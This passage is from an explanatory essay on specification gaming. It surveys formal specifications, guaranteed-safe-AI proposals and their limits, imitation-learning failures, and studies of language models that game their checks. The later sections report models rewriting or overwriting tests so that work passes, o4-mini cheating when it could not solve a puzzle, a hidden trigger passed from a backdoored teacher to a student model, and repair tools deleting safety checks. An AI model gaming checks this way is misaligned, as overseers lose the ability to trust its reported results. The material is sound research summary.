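When p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 gives the right behaviour. When p is 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works, and a bigger one only makes the trap look worse.

The formula "no bad state until the goal" favours the second route whatever the value of p. Much of the formula's advantage comes from memory. The learner must remember whether it has touched a bad state, so the first contact counts as failure and later contacts change nothing. Littman and colleagues point out that a reward can depend on this memory too. Their example is therefore evidence against rewards that depend only on the current state, but much weaker evidence against rewards in general.

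A learner sometimes cannot learn to satisfy a formula in ordinary temporal logic. For example, the formula G *good* means "stay in the good state forever", and an agent might have two actions that each keep it there with some probability per step. If that probability is exactly 1, the formula holds, but if it is 0.9999, the agent will eventually leave and the formula is certain to fail. No finite number of trials can tell these two cases apart, so no learner can be sure of choosing well.

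This is why Littman and colleagues proposed *geometric* linear temporal logic, or GLTL, in which "always" and "eventually" have a small chance of expiring at each step. If "always" expires with probability 0.1 per step, it means "for the next ten steps or so". An action with a 0.1% chance per step of leaving the good state then satisfies the formula about 99% of the time, instead of never. Small errors in the learner's estimates also have little effect.

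However, the formula no longer means what it did. A robot arm that holds a block up for 100 steps and then drops it satisfies this version of "always" more than 99.99% of the time. The designer can make the window longer, but the learner then needs better estimates of its environment. Even with an exact language, the designer still has to choose between a formula that captures the intent and one that a system can learn.

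### When the translation goes wrong

Most learning systems need a reward signal to train on, so someone has to translate a formal specification into rewards. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) argues that this translation can create unintended behaviour. A *reward machine* is an automaton that tracks progress through a task and gives rewards along the way. An *omega-regular* specification describes behaviour that goes on forever, and linear temporal logic is one way to write it.

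In their example, a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, and an electrical wire dangles across the path between rooms A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by going from A to B through D and C and coming back the same way. Or it can try to fix the wire, with a 1 in 5 chance of being disabled. If the repair works, the robot can use the short loop from then on.

Translating "keep patrolling" into a reward for each completed round favours the repair. Suppose every stretch between neighbouring rooms takes the same time. The short loop has four stretches and the safe route has six, so a robot that survives the repair completes 1.5 times as many rounds. With very light discounting, the expected reward of the risky plan is about 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times that of the safe one. A robot that correctly maximises expected reward therefore chooses the risky plan, which has only a 0.8 probability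 of keeping the patrol going forever, although the designer wanted the safe plan, which is certain to do so.

Hahn and colleagues solve this by ranking the two aims. The robot must first maximise the probability of completing rounds forever, and it uses the discounted reward only to choose between plans that do equally well on that measure. They suggest the same approach for a boat-racing game that rewards hitting targets, where the designers had assumed that the agent would also finish the race. Finishing would rank above hitting targets.

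The patrol example adapts an earlier one that exposed a fault in a particular translation of formulas into rewards. A careful designer can avoid this fault by using one of several translations that researchers have since proved correct. But a correct translation preserves only what somebody wrote in the formula, and Hahn and colleagues say that nobody can eliminate specification gaming in advance. They consider it useful to detect gaming because it points to a constraint that somebody forgot to write down.

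### Are goals easier to get right?

Goals might still be safer if people made fewer mistakes when writing them than when writing rewards. Many researchers have assumed that they do, and *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this assumption on people without AI expertise. The study used three small tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car collecting a passenger while keeping its battery charged. Each task had six or seven true-or-false facts and four or five actions.

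For each of the three tasks, fifteen people watched videos of the desired behaviour and then specified it as both a goal and a reward. They gave a goal by picking the facts that should be true at the end, and a reward by filling in a table of scores for taking each action while each fact was true. Another fifteen people predicted behaviour from a finished specification.

Only 17.8% of the participants' goals were correct, compared with 46.7% of their rewards. The most common mistake was to describe the procedure instead of the end state, by including a condition that was true only partway through the task. For example, people included "the robot is holding the suitcase" in the goal for a task that ends with the suitcase on the floor.

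Rani and colleagues suspected that the videos were partly to blame and ran two follow-ups. In one, new videos highlighted facts as they became false, and five new participants got 73.3% of goals and 66.7% of rewards right, a difference of one answer in fifteen. In the other, fifteen people gave scores to facts without reference to actions, and they got 66.7% right for both forms. Prediction accuracy was also similar, at 93.3% for goals and 91.1% for rewards. These results suggest that neither form has a clear advantage in accuracy, and that the large gap in the main study came from how it presented the tasks.

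People still strongly preferred goals. Of those writing specifications, 86.7% found goals easier and 73.3% found them more intuitive. Rewards took them about 1.8 times as long and felt like more work. The ease of writing goals is a benefit, but it also means a designer's confidence in a goal is weak evidence that the goal is right.

For specification gaming, the kind of mistake matters more than the number of mistakes. A goal that requires the robot to be holding a suitcase it has put down is impossible to achieve, so the failure is obvious and the robot has nothing to exploit. The dangerous mistake is leaving out a requirement, which the participants seldom did. But they chose from a short list that already contained every relevant fact. In the brick-stacking task, by contrast, nobody had listed "the right way up". The study is also small, and Rani and colleagues call its findings preliminary.

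The paper includes two propositions about how goals relate to rewards. According to Proposition 1, any possible sequence of states and actions that never repeats a state is optimal under some reward function, even if no goal makes it optimal. For instance, a goal cannot make a robot take a detour, because the shortest plan will skip it. But the proof uses a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every other sequence optimal too, so it offers little help to a designer who wants the detour.

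Conversely, Proposition 2 turns a correct goal into a correct reward. The reward is a fixed amount r⁺ for each goal fact that holds when the agent chooses to exit the task, and zero otherwise. Discounting then encourages the agent to finish quickly. The argument for the proposition assumes that the agent receives a reward only when the whole goal holds, but the rewards are added up fact by fact, so an agent that exits when half the goal facts hold receives half the full reward.

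Suppose a goal consists of two facts, and the agent can make one true in two steps or both true in six. With a discount factor of 0.8, leaving after two steps is worth 0.64r⁺, while staying to the end is worth only 2 × 0.8⁶r⁺ ≈ 0.52r⁺, so the agent leaves with one fact still unachieved. The proposition needs either a discount factor closer to 1 (above about 0.84 here) or a reward given only when all the facts hold. The error is easy to fix, but it shows that a mistake in one line of algebra can turn a correct goal into a gameable reward.

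### Guarantees about AI systems

The most ambitious version of this argument relies on proof. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods called *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the model, with either a formal proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

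For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model would cover other road users, the weather and the car's own components. Monitors would check whether the world model's assumptions still held while the car was driving. If they did not, a backup system with a smaller set of safety rules would take over.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications, world models and verifiers by how much safety each would provide. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete encoding of everything people might want. World models range from a learned black-box simulator to models verified against the laws of physics. Verifiers range from ad hoc testing to a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think only the top three of their eleven verifier levels give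 strong guarantees.

They do not claim that formal specifications escape Goodhart's law, and they accept that a specification may have to be very accurate, especially for a system that plans well. They therefore agree with the view that any imperfect specification can be gamed. They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a specification, and that AI can help write better ones, for instance by finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results.

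The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. In a simple calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps supports a confidence of (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.1%, this is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Other failures can occur even when ε is small. Automatically built controllers have satisfied their formulas by making the formulas' assumptions false, and proof checkers have had bugs.

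To the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can plan reliably, in which case accurate models must be possible. This second reply seems weaker. A model that is good enough for an AI system to plan with need not be one that people can inspect, and the paper itself accepts that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability where human behaviour is concerned. (It suggests modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and verifying the system against all of them.)

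### Whether the hard part is the proof

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the proposal focuses on the wrong part of the problem. AI may well get better at proving theorems, but he says that producing the model and the specification is harder, and he sees little sign that AI will transform either task soon.

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to check that the landing software was free of certain internal faults. The check did not cover the landing itself or the possibility that a defective transistor would stop the software. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. By that estimate, even a perfect proof about the code would leave about 80% of the risk unaddressed.

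The gap is wider in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to bound the risk that a DNA synthesis machine produces something harmful. Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effect on a person would require simulating the whole body over years, whereas a leading effort in 2022 simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes much the same objection, but welcomes verified software for its own sake. Dickson adds that even with a flawless proof about a machine, a buyer can't easily check that the machine they have is the one the proof describes.

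One commenter objected that Dickson had attacked a stronger proposal than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. They also list more modest targets, such as synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which require a list of forbidden sequences but no simulated bodies. The objection is fair, but the difficulty then lies in making the list complete. A machine that refuses every listed sequence satisfies its specification even if it prints a dangerous one that nobody thought to include.

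Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied in the discussion of Dickson's essay that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, as they already do with some software, and don't have to verify arbitrary ones. He also argued that physics and engineering have precise models of most of what matters in everyday life, and that researchers are now writing these into proof assistants. When another commenter asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he said his aim was narrower. He wants to protect infrastructure against attack by AI systems, using software that has no security holes and hardware that does not leak its keys. An untrusted AI system could propose a design with a proof, and people would use the design only if a trusted program accepted the proof.

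This suits formal methods much better, because the property concerns the protected system, whose designers know what it is for. Another participant explained that a programmer can prove that a program has no buffer overflows, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is far harder to prove that the program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that sets off an unknown bug in somebody else's database. Even to state that property, the programmer would have to describe every way the rest of the world can be harmed. This is the same problem of omitted attributes that makes reward functions fail.

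In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence at the same time. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one that people assume to be safe, and artificial general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human capability. These definitions are strict, so a system that is right nearly all the time still counts as unsafe. The result also does not rule out proofs about particular programs, which Dickson and Omohundro both want engineers to pursue.

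## The view that learning from demonstrations leaves nothing to game

Rewards, goals, constraints and formulas all require somebody to write down what counts as doing the task. A designer who records people doing it can skip that step. The simplest way to learn from such recordings is *behavioural cloning*, which treats each recorded moment as an example, with the state as the question and the demonstrator's action as the answer. Training adjusts a policy π so that it gives the recorded actions a high probability, by minimising

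L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

over the N recorded pairs of state and action. Nothing in this expression depends on what happens after the action.

Imitation looks safe because a cloned arm, unlike the arm that learned to flip the brick, doesn't try out actions during training and has no access to the height *b*, so it gains nothing by flipping it. If one demonstration in a hundred uses a loophole, a system that copies them will use one about 1% of the time, however long it trains. By contrast, the system that chose the shortest of 1,000 passing plans used a loophole every time.

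A cloned policy still has a score, the loss, but only the demonstrator's own behaviour can earn a perfect one if the training data cover everything the demonstrator might do. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, consider a closely related loss for training one language model to copy another. They note that it reaches zero only if the two models assign the same probabilities, given the same coverage. A reward for height, by contrast, can score a flipped block as highly as a stacked one. But real recordings never cover everything, and several methods of learning from them do more than copy.

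### Failures that are not gaming

A cloned policy learns only from situations that the demonstrator encountered. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that if a language model copying a teacher makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it drifts further and further from anything it saw in training. This is called *compounding error*.

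In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell bound how much a learned policy's mistakes can add to its cost. If the policy errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then its expected cost over T steps exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT². The bound grows with the square of T because the policy can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, and that mistake can raise the cost of every remaining step.

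For example, if ε is 0.1%, a policy that immediately recovers from every mistake loses an average of 0.1 steps in a 100-step task and 0.2 in a 200-step task. If it never recovers, it loses an average of about 4.9 and 18.8 steps respectively, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. One remedy, which the Thinking Machines post credits to an algorithm called DAgger, is to let the policy act and have the teacher evaluate the situations it gets into.

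The other well-known failure is *causal confusion*, which *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) identified as a fundamental problem for learning from demonstrations. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines a confused policy as one that relies on features that correlate with the expert's actions but don't cause them. Such a policy has a low loss on the demonstrations but performs badly when it has to act.

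*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) examines a common case in which the misleading feature is the demonstrator's previous action. If a driver waits at a red light for 300 frames of a recording and then drives for 300, the rule "repeat the previous action" correctly predicts 598 of the 599 actions after the first (99.8%). But a car that follows this rule while stopped at the light never starts moving.

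De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train a policy under many different assumptions about which inputs matter, then choose between these assumptions by acting in the environment. They tested it only in fairly simple synthetic settings. The copycat paper assumes from the start that the previous action is the misleading input, so its method needs no such trials. This keeps the method closer to pure imitation, since choosing policies by how well they perform when tried would reintroduce a score.

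Neither failure is specification gaming, although causal confusion comes close, because a confused policy fits the recordings and would satisfy the specification if the recordings were all of it. But the designers asked for a policy that acts as the demonstrator would, and the stationary car fails to do so at every frame after the light changes. Like the agent that ran past the coin, it would score badly if someone kept checking it, in this case against a human driver. Nothing in the training favoured standing still as an outcome, either.

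### Guessing what the demonstrator wanted

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is meant to recover the aim behind the demonstrations instead of copying the actions. It first estimates a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. This training is ordinary reinforcement learning, so a mistake in the estimate has the same consequences as a mistake in a hand-written reward.

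Errors in the inferred reward are hard to rule out because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a reward of zero everywhere explains any demonstration, since it makes every behaviour optimal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann considered demonstrators who make mistakes, which means a method must also guess how people turn their wishes into actions. Someone who stacks bricks may want them stacked and be good at it, or may want them unstacked and consistently do the opposite of what they want. The demonstrations fit both accounts, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler explanations does not exclude the absurd ones.

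In the brick task, suppose the method is choosing between two rewards, one for the final height *b* and one for a red block standing upright on the blue one. Recordings of careful stacking are optimal under both. If the method selects the height reward, flipping the block again earns a high reward.

Demonstrations have an advantage here over a hand-written reward because they also show what people chose not to do. If the method assumes that the demonstrator wanted to finish quickly, the recordings are evidence that height wasn't the only goal, since someone who cared only about height would have saved effort by flipping the block. But the method can draw this conclusion only if its model of the task includes flipping, a possibility that Popov and colleagues overlooked when they wrote their reward, even though they knew the task well.

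### A learned judge

*Adversarial imitation* does not use a fixed reward. Its best-known method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a classifier called the *discriminator* to tell the demonstrator's steps from the policy's. The discriminator's output D(s, a) is near 1 for steps that look like the demonstrator's and near 0 for steps that look like the policy's. The policy earns reward when the discriminator classifies its steps as the demonstrator's, and the two train together. The discriminator therefore acts as a checker, and the policy searches for behaviour that it will accept. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, report that GAIL can learn most of a standard set of simulated tasks from four demonstrations but may need as many as 25 million steps of practice.

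Kostrikov and colleagues found that agents could exploit the reward no matter how accurate the discriminator was. One common formula turns the discriminator's output, D, into the reward −log(1 − D), which is never negative. An extra step can only add to the total, so an agent gains by prolonging the task. Another formula, log D, is never positive, so an extra step can only lower the total and an agent gains by ending the attempt early.

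In the paper's smallest example, the demonstrator goes from a start to a midpoint to a goal. The agent goes to the midpoint, back to the start, to the midpoint again and then to the goal. The step from start to midpoint makes up half of each one's steps, so a fully trained discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The step from midpoint to goal makes up half of the demonstrator's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so it gets D = 2/3. The step back to the start appears in no demonstration and earns nothing.

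The paper's figures imply base-10 logarithms, which make the step to the midpoint worth 0.30 and the step to the goal worth 0.48. At a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns 0.77 and the loop earns 1.06. The direct route would win only if the final step were worth about 50 times as much as the first.

The team then fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so that it carried no information about the demonstrator, and tested the agent on a simulated hopping task that gives a bonus for every step survived. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's reward, which was more than behavioural cloning achieved from real demonstrations. So an adversarial method can do well because the sign of its score happens to suit the task. The sign did not suit two other tasks, in which a simulated arm had to reach or push a block quickly, and an agent using the same formula and 600 demonstrations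 failed completely on them.

The looping agent is gaming its specification, because it earns a high score for resembling the demonstrator by doing something the demonstrator never did. The cause was an unstated assumption that everything after the end of an attempt is worth zero. Kostrikov and colleagues made "the task is over" a state that the discriminator scores like any other. Demonstrators reach this state promptly, so the agent now earns reward for reaching it. With this change, the arm quickly learned both tasks.

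### Language models that copy other models

Language models also learn from demonstrations, often written by other models. In *distillation*, a student model learns to reproduce the output of a teacher model. If the student trains on text that the teacher has already written, this is essentially behavioural cloning. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher grades every token (a word or piece of a word). *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained this way.

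For a token y that follows the text h, the grade is

A = log π_teacher(y | h) − log π_student(y | h).

If the teacher gives the token a probability of 50% and the student gives it 10%, the grade is about 1.6 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 1%, the grade is about −2.3. *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (Ko, Abdali and colleagues, 2026) shows that this grade acts as a reward for each token, which makes the method a form of reinforcement learning.

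The Thinking Machines post nevertheless calls the score "unhackable". It argues that a student whose predictions diverge little from the teacher's must be doing what the teacher considers desirable. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, describe a case in which training instead made the student's answers overlong and often repetitive. They used Qwen3-4B to teach a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and tested both on problems from a mathematics contest. At first, about 4% of the student's answers hit the length limit and about 4% were severely repetitive. After training, 99.4% hit the limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's own answers hit the limit 2.1% of the time and were never severely repetitive.

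The optimisation had gone smoothly. When Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by the teacher's average grade per token, the top tenth were unusually long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. This is probably because repeated text is easy to predict. Even a teacher that would never start repeating itself can give a high probability to each further repetition once the student has started. In a milder example from the Thinking Machines post, a student's wrong final answer received no penalty because it followed predictably from the wrong reasoning before it.

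Averaging the grades over tokens also rewards padding. If a bad 200-token answer has an average grade of −1, adding 7,800 repeated tokens with a grade of about 0 raises the average to −0.025. The version Thinking Machines Lab used also accounts for only the next token, so it doesn't penalize the student for the consequences of starting to repeat itself.

The word "unhackable" is accurate for a student that matches its teacher everywhere, because no difference is left to exploit, but less so when the student can't match its teacher and also generates the text on which the teacher grades it. Cui and colleagues reduced the problem by ignoring answers that hit the length limit, which raised average accuracy on four mathematics contests from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting with a student already trained on worked examples raised it to 16.4%. Even the collapsed student had improved on its original 1.4%.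 The experiments cover only small models and mathematics, and training went well with other pairings of teacher and student.

Tiapkin and colleagues studied a related problem that they call *teacher hacking*, in which a student gets closer to its teacher while getting further from what the teacher was meant to represent. Normally nobody can measure the distance to that intended target, so they used one model as an oracle that defines the correct behaviour, trained a teacher to copy the oracle, and then trained a student to copy the teacher. When the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, it kept getting closer to the teacher but moved away from the oracle. This did not happen when the teacher or the student generated new answers throughout training.

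This finding is compatible with the collapse that Cui and colleagues found, even though their student was constantly generating new answers, because the two studies concern different weaknesses. A fixed set of answers lets a student learn the quirks of particular examples, which more varied data can fix. Letting the student write its own answers removes that problem but lets it drift towards text that the teacher grades unreliably. Teacher hacking on fixed data is also closer to ordinary overfitting than to the brick flip, because the student isn't choosing among outcomes.

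### Demonstrations that contain cheating

Demonstrators may game the task themselves. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a few of the examples show such gaming. The model must solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. It can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the numbers or the target, or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

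OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, supplied the demonstrations. It sometimes cheated without being asked to when it couldn't find a solution. The team followed common practice and kept the 15,599 attempts that passed the test, of which about 1.2% (roughly 190) were cheats. Other models trained on these attempts almost never cheated. The case for imitation predicts this result, since a model that imitates should cheat at about the rate found in its demonstrations.

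The team then trained the models further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing the test. Cheating appeared within 100 training steps in most of the larger models, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on more than 96% of puzzles. Without the demonstrations, the same reinforcement learning had led only two of eight models to cheat, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wasn't one of them. Susceptibility varied a good deal, and Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated even after seeing the demonstrations.

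Two further tests suggest that the cheating examples caused the cheating. When the team removed them before training and kept everything else the same, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any condition. Smaller models given a fixed 2,000 examples began cheating sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples were cheats than when 5% were. The demonstrations also seem to have taught a particular way to cheat, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone changed the target.

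Imitation introduced the cheat at a rate too low to notice, and the search for reward then made it the usual strategy. The demonstrations contained the cheat because the team had selected them with the same weak test. A designer who collects many attempts and keeps those that pass has searched for whatever passes the test before any imitation begins.

Removing every cheat from the demonstrations may still not prevent gaming. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with some test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that input as a special case, which they counted as a hack. They first told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and 28% of its answers were hacks. They then trained the model only on honest answers, many of which they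 had checked by hand, with the instruction removed. Afterwards, it hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they trained it on honest answers with the instruction left in, it hacked less.

Every final answer in the training data was honest, but the reasoning before it often was not. Half of the reasoning mentioned the test cases, and in 32% the model stated an intention to pass them. Sometimes the model considered writing a special case but then wrote a correct program. The most likely explanation is that the model copied the habit of thinking about the tests and then sometimes acted on it.

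The result is stronger evidence against the case for imitation than *Countdown-Code* is, because the training contained no reward and no example of the misbehaviour. But its scope is narrow, since the training set had only 146 examples and the effect depended on the model. The same data made GPT-4o hack more but reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in. Readers of the post asked for a version trained on the answers without the reasoning, to test whether the reasoning was responsible, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed this would be valuable. They also think their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

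*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reverses the procedure. It collects answers to prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model on those answers as if the prompts had permitted it. According to the paper, this kept models from learning to overwrite evaluation code and flatter users, even though the training signal mistakenly reinforced such behaviour.

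A student can also copy behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in its teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which the teacher behaves harmfully only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. A clean student trained on prompts containing the trigger acquired the same behaviour, but became better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger. A student can therefore look safer on ordinary tests after copying something dangerous. The attacker had to corrupt both the teacher and the prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that such behaviour arises by accident.

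### What copying costs

A system that only copies is unlikely to become better than its demonstrator. In one of Cui and colleagues' successful runs, the student's first-attempt success rate on contest problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, just below its teacher's 39.3%. They then looked for problems that the student could solve only after training, giving the untrained student another 768 attempts at each candidate and checking the solutions by hand. They found none. Training had made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but there was no sign that it could solve new ones.

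On-policy distillation may be especially limited in this way, because the student learns only from text it can already produce. Cui and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on the teacher's own solutions can extend what a student is able to solve. But Thinking Machines Lab notes that a student trained that way may pick up its teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

If a better demonstrator exists, the limit may not matter much. The Thinking Machines post reproduces figures from Qwen3's developers, who improved one model in two ways. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics contest from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation from a stronger teacher raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. But the teacher must first acquire its ability. In Cui and colleagues' successful run, the teacher had itself been trained by reinforcement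 learning, starting from the same model as the student, so the student was copying what reinforcement learning had already found.

Tasks that nobody can yet do well have no expert to copy. A program that only imitated expert Go players would probably not have played the AlphaGo move that astonished them. Designers who want a system to outperform its demonstrators usually reintroduce some search, either by using a score to choose among human-like actions or by training first on recorded demonstrations and then on a reward, as Rajeswaran and colleagues did with their simulated hand.

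## Goals reached in unintended ways

When nobody can demonstrate a task well enough to copy, designers often test the result instead. Programmers, for example, usually accept a change to a program once it passes a set of tests. "All tests pass" is a goal predicate, and researchers built tools that searched for programs satisfying it well before language models could write useful code. Some of these tools did no learning and received no reward, so they isolate the effect of the goal better than most systems trained today.

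### Repairing programs until the tests pass

GenProg is a tool that tries to fix bugs automatically. It takes a faulty program, some tests that the program fails and some that it passes, and searches for an altered version that passes every test. The search is modelled on evolution, so versions that pass more tests have more offspring.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers in the field. In one, a team at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The team wanted the original numbers back in order, but the goal as stated in their tests didn't require the output to contain those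 numbers.

In a second experiment, candidates were graded on how close their output came to the contents of some target files, whereas the sorting tests could only pass or fail. One candidate deleted the files, and the comparison then gave every candidate a perfect score. The request was reasonable here, but the checker failed. In a third project, the researchers limited programs' processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time.

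The collection also includes an evolved player of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe, entered in a 1997 student competition with an infinitely large board. The player won many of its games by opening with a move to a very distant square. The opposing programs expanded their record of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. Winning the match was a simple goal, but the students had assumed that every program would still be running at the end.

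These stories do not show how common such behaviour is. Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection and do not report how often GenProg's repairs were sound.

### An audit of the repairs

GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in real programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) tested those patches, along with patches from two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. They ran each patched program on the test inputs and compared its output with the correct output. They called a patch *plausible* if every output was correct, then examined each plausible patch to see whether it fixed the defect.

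| Tool | Patches checked | Plausible | Plausible and equivalent to one deletion | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

GenProg's five correct patches covered only two of the 105 defects. (Qi and colleagues note that 36 of the 105 were not bugs at all but places where the developers had deliberately changed what the program did.)

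The other 409 patches failed in two different ways. For 304 of them, the patched program gave wrong output even on the test inputs, so the goal as anyone would have described it was not met, but the checker accepted them. In libtiff, an image-processing library, 137 bad patches got through because 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program had finished without reporting an error. The other 167 were for the programming language PHP, whose test script was itself written in PHP. GenProg ran that script using the patched version of PHP, so a bad patch could break the script that was supposed to catch it.

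The remaining 105 patches met the goal but either left the defect in place or replaced it with another. The goal was poorly stated, because the tests covered too little of what the program was meant to do. Nearly all the plausible patches had the same effect as removing part of the program, for example deleting a block of code or returning early from a function.

Qi and colleagues explain how this happens, using the example of a safety check that sometimes triggers when it shouldn't. If one test exposes the error but no test covers a case where the check should trigger, a patch that removes the check passes every test. In libtiff, patches of this kind brought back a security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine. A human programmer given the same tests would be unlikely to remove the check, knowing why it is there. Qi and colleagues conclude that tests adequate for human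 programmers may not be enough for automatic repair.

The team also corrected the scripts, added a test to expose each bad patch, and reran GenProg on every defect for which it had produced one. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After the team added two more tests, it produced no patches. The stronger tests stopped the gaming but did not make GenProg better at repairing programs, likely in part because it could produce few correct patches. A later tool could in principle produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have produced only three of those patches.

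*Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) describes weak tests as a problem common to repair techniques that, like GenProg, rely on tests.

### Patches written by language models

Language-model tools now attempt the same job. The widely used benchmark SWE-bench tests them on reports of real problems in 12 Python projects and accepts a patch if certain tests pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied the accepted patches of three such tools on 500 tasks that human developers had screened for quality.

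The benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed in their own fix. When the team ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. The team then used a language model to write new tests that would reveal differences in behaviour between each accepted patch and the developers' fix, and found differences for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. From these results, they estimate that about 11% of accepted patches are incorrect. An audit of an earlier tool based on GPT-4, summarised in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found that a similar share, 12.75% of 251 patches, passed but were wrong.

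One of the wrong patches resembles GenProg's. A mathematics library raised an error when creating ordinary points in a certain mode, wrongly reporting that their coordinates were imaginary. The developers corrected the test for imaginary numbers, whereas the tool switched the test off in that mode. This removed the error but also allowed points that did have imaginary coordinates.

Even so, 11% is far below the 95% of GenProg's plausible patches that were wrong. The tasks and test suites differ, so the gap doesn't measure progress. Part of it may exist because GenProg tried one version after another against the same tests used to judge it, whereas SWE-bench normally hides the deciding tests from the tool. Many of the wrong SWE-bench patches are therefore probably ordinary mistakes that the tests missed, rather than the result of a search for loopholes.

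### Tests that contradict the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this ambiguity by building tasks that cannot be passed honestly. They took coding tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, and altered the tests to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong answer, for example 3 when the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different answers for the same input. The program is supposed to follow the description, but any program that passes the tests must depart from it.

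The altered SWE-bench set had 349 tasks in each version. Zhong and colleagues checked that the developers' original fix failed the altered tests, and discarded the tasks where it passed. They could not run this check on the 103 puzzles because they had no reference solutions for them. The models could read and edit the tests, though they were told not to edit them. They could also submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed.

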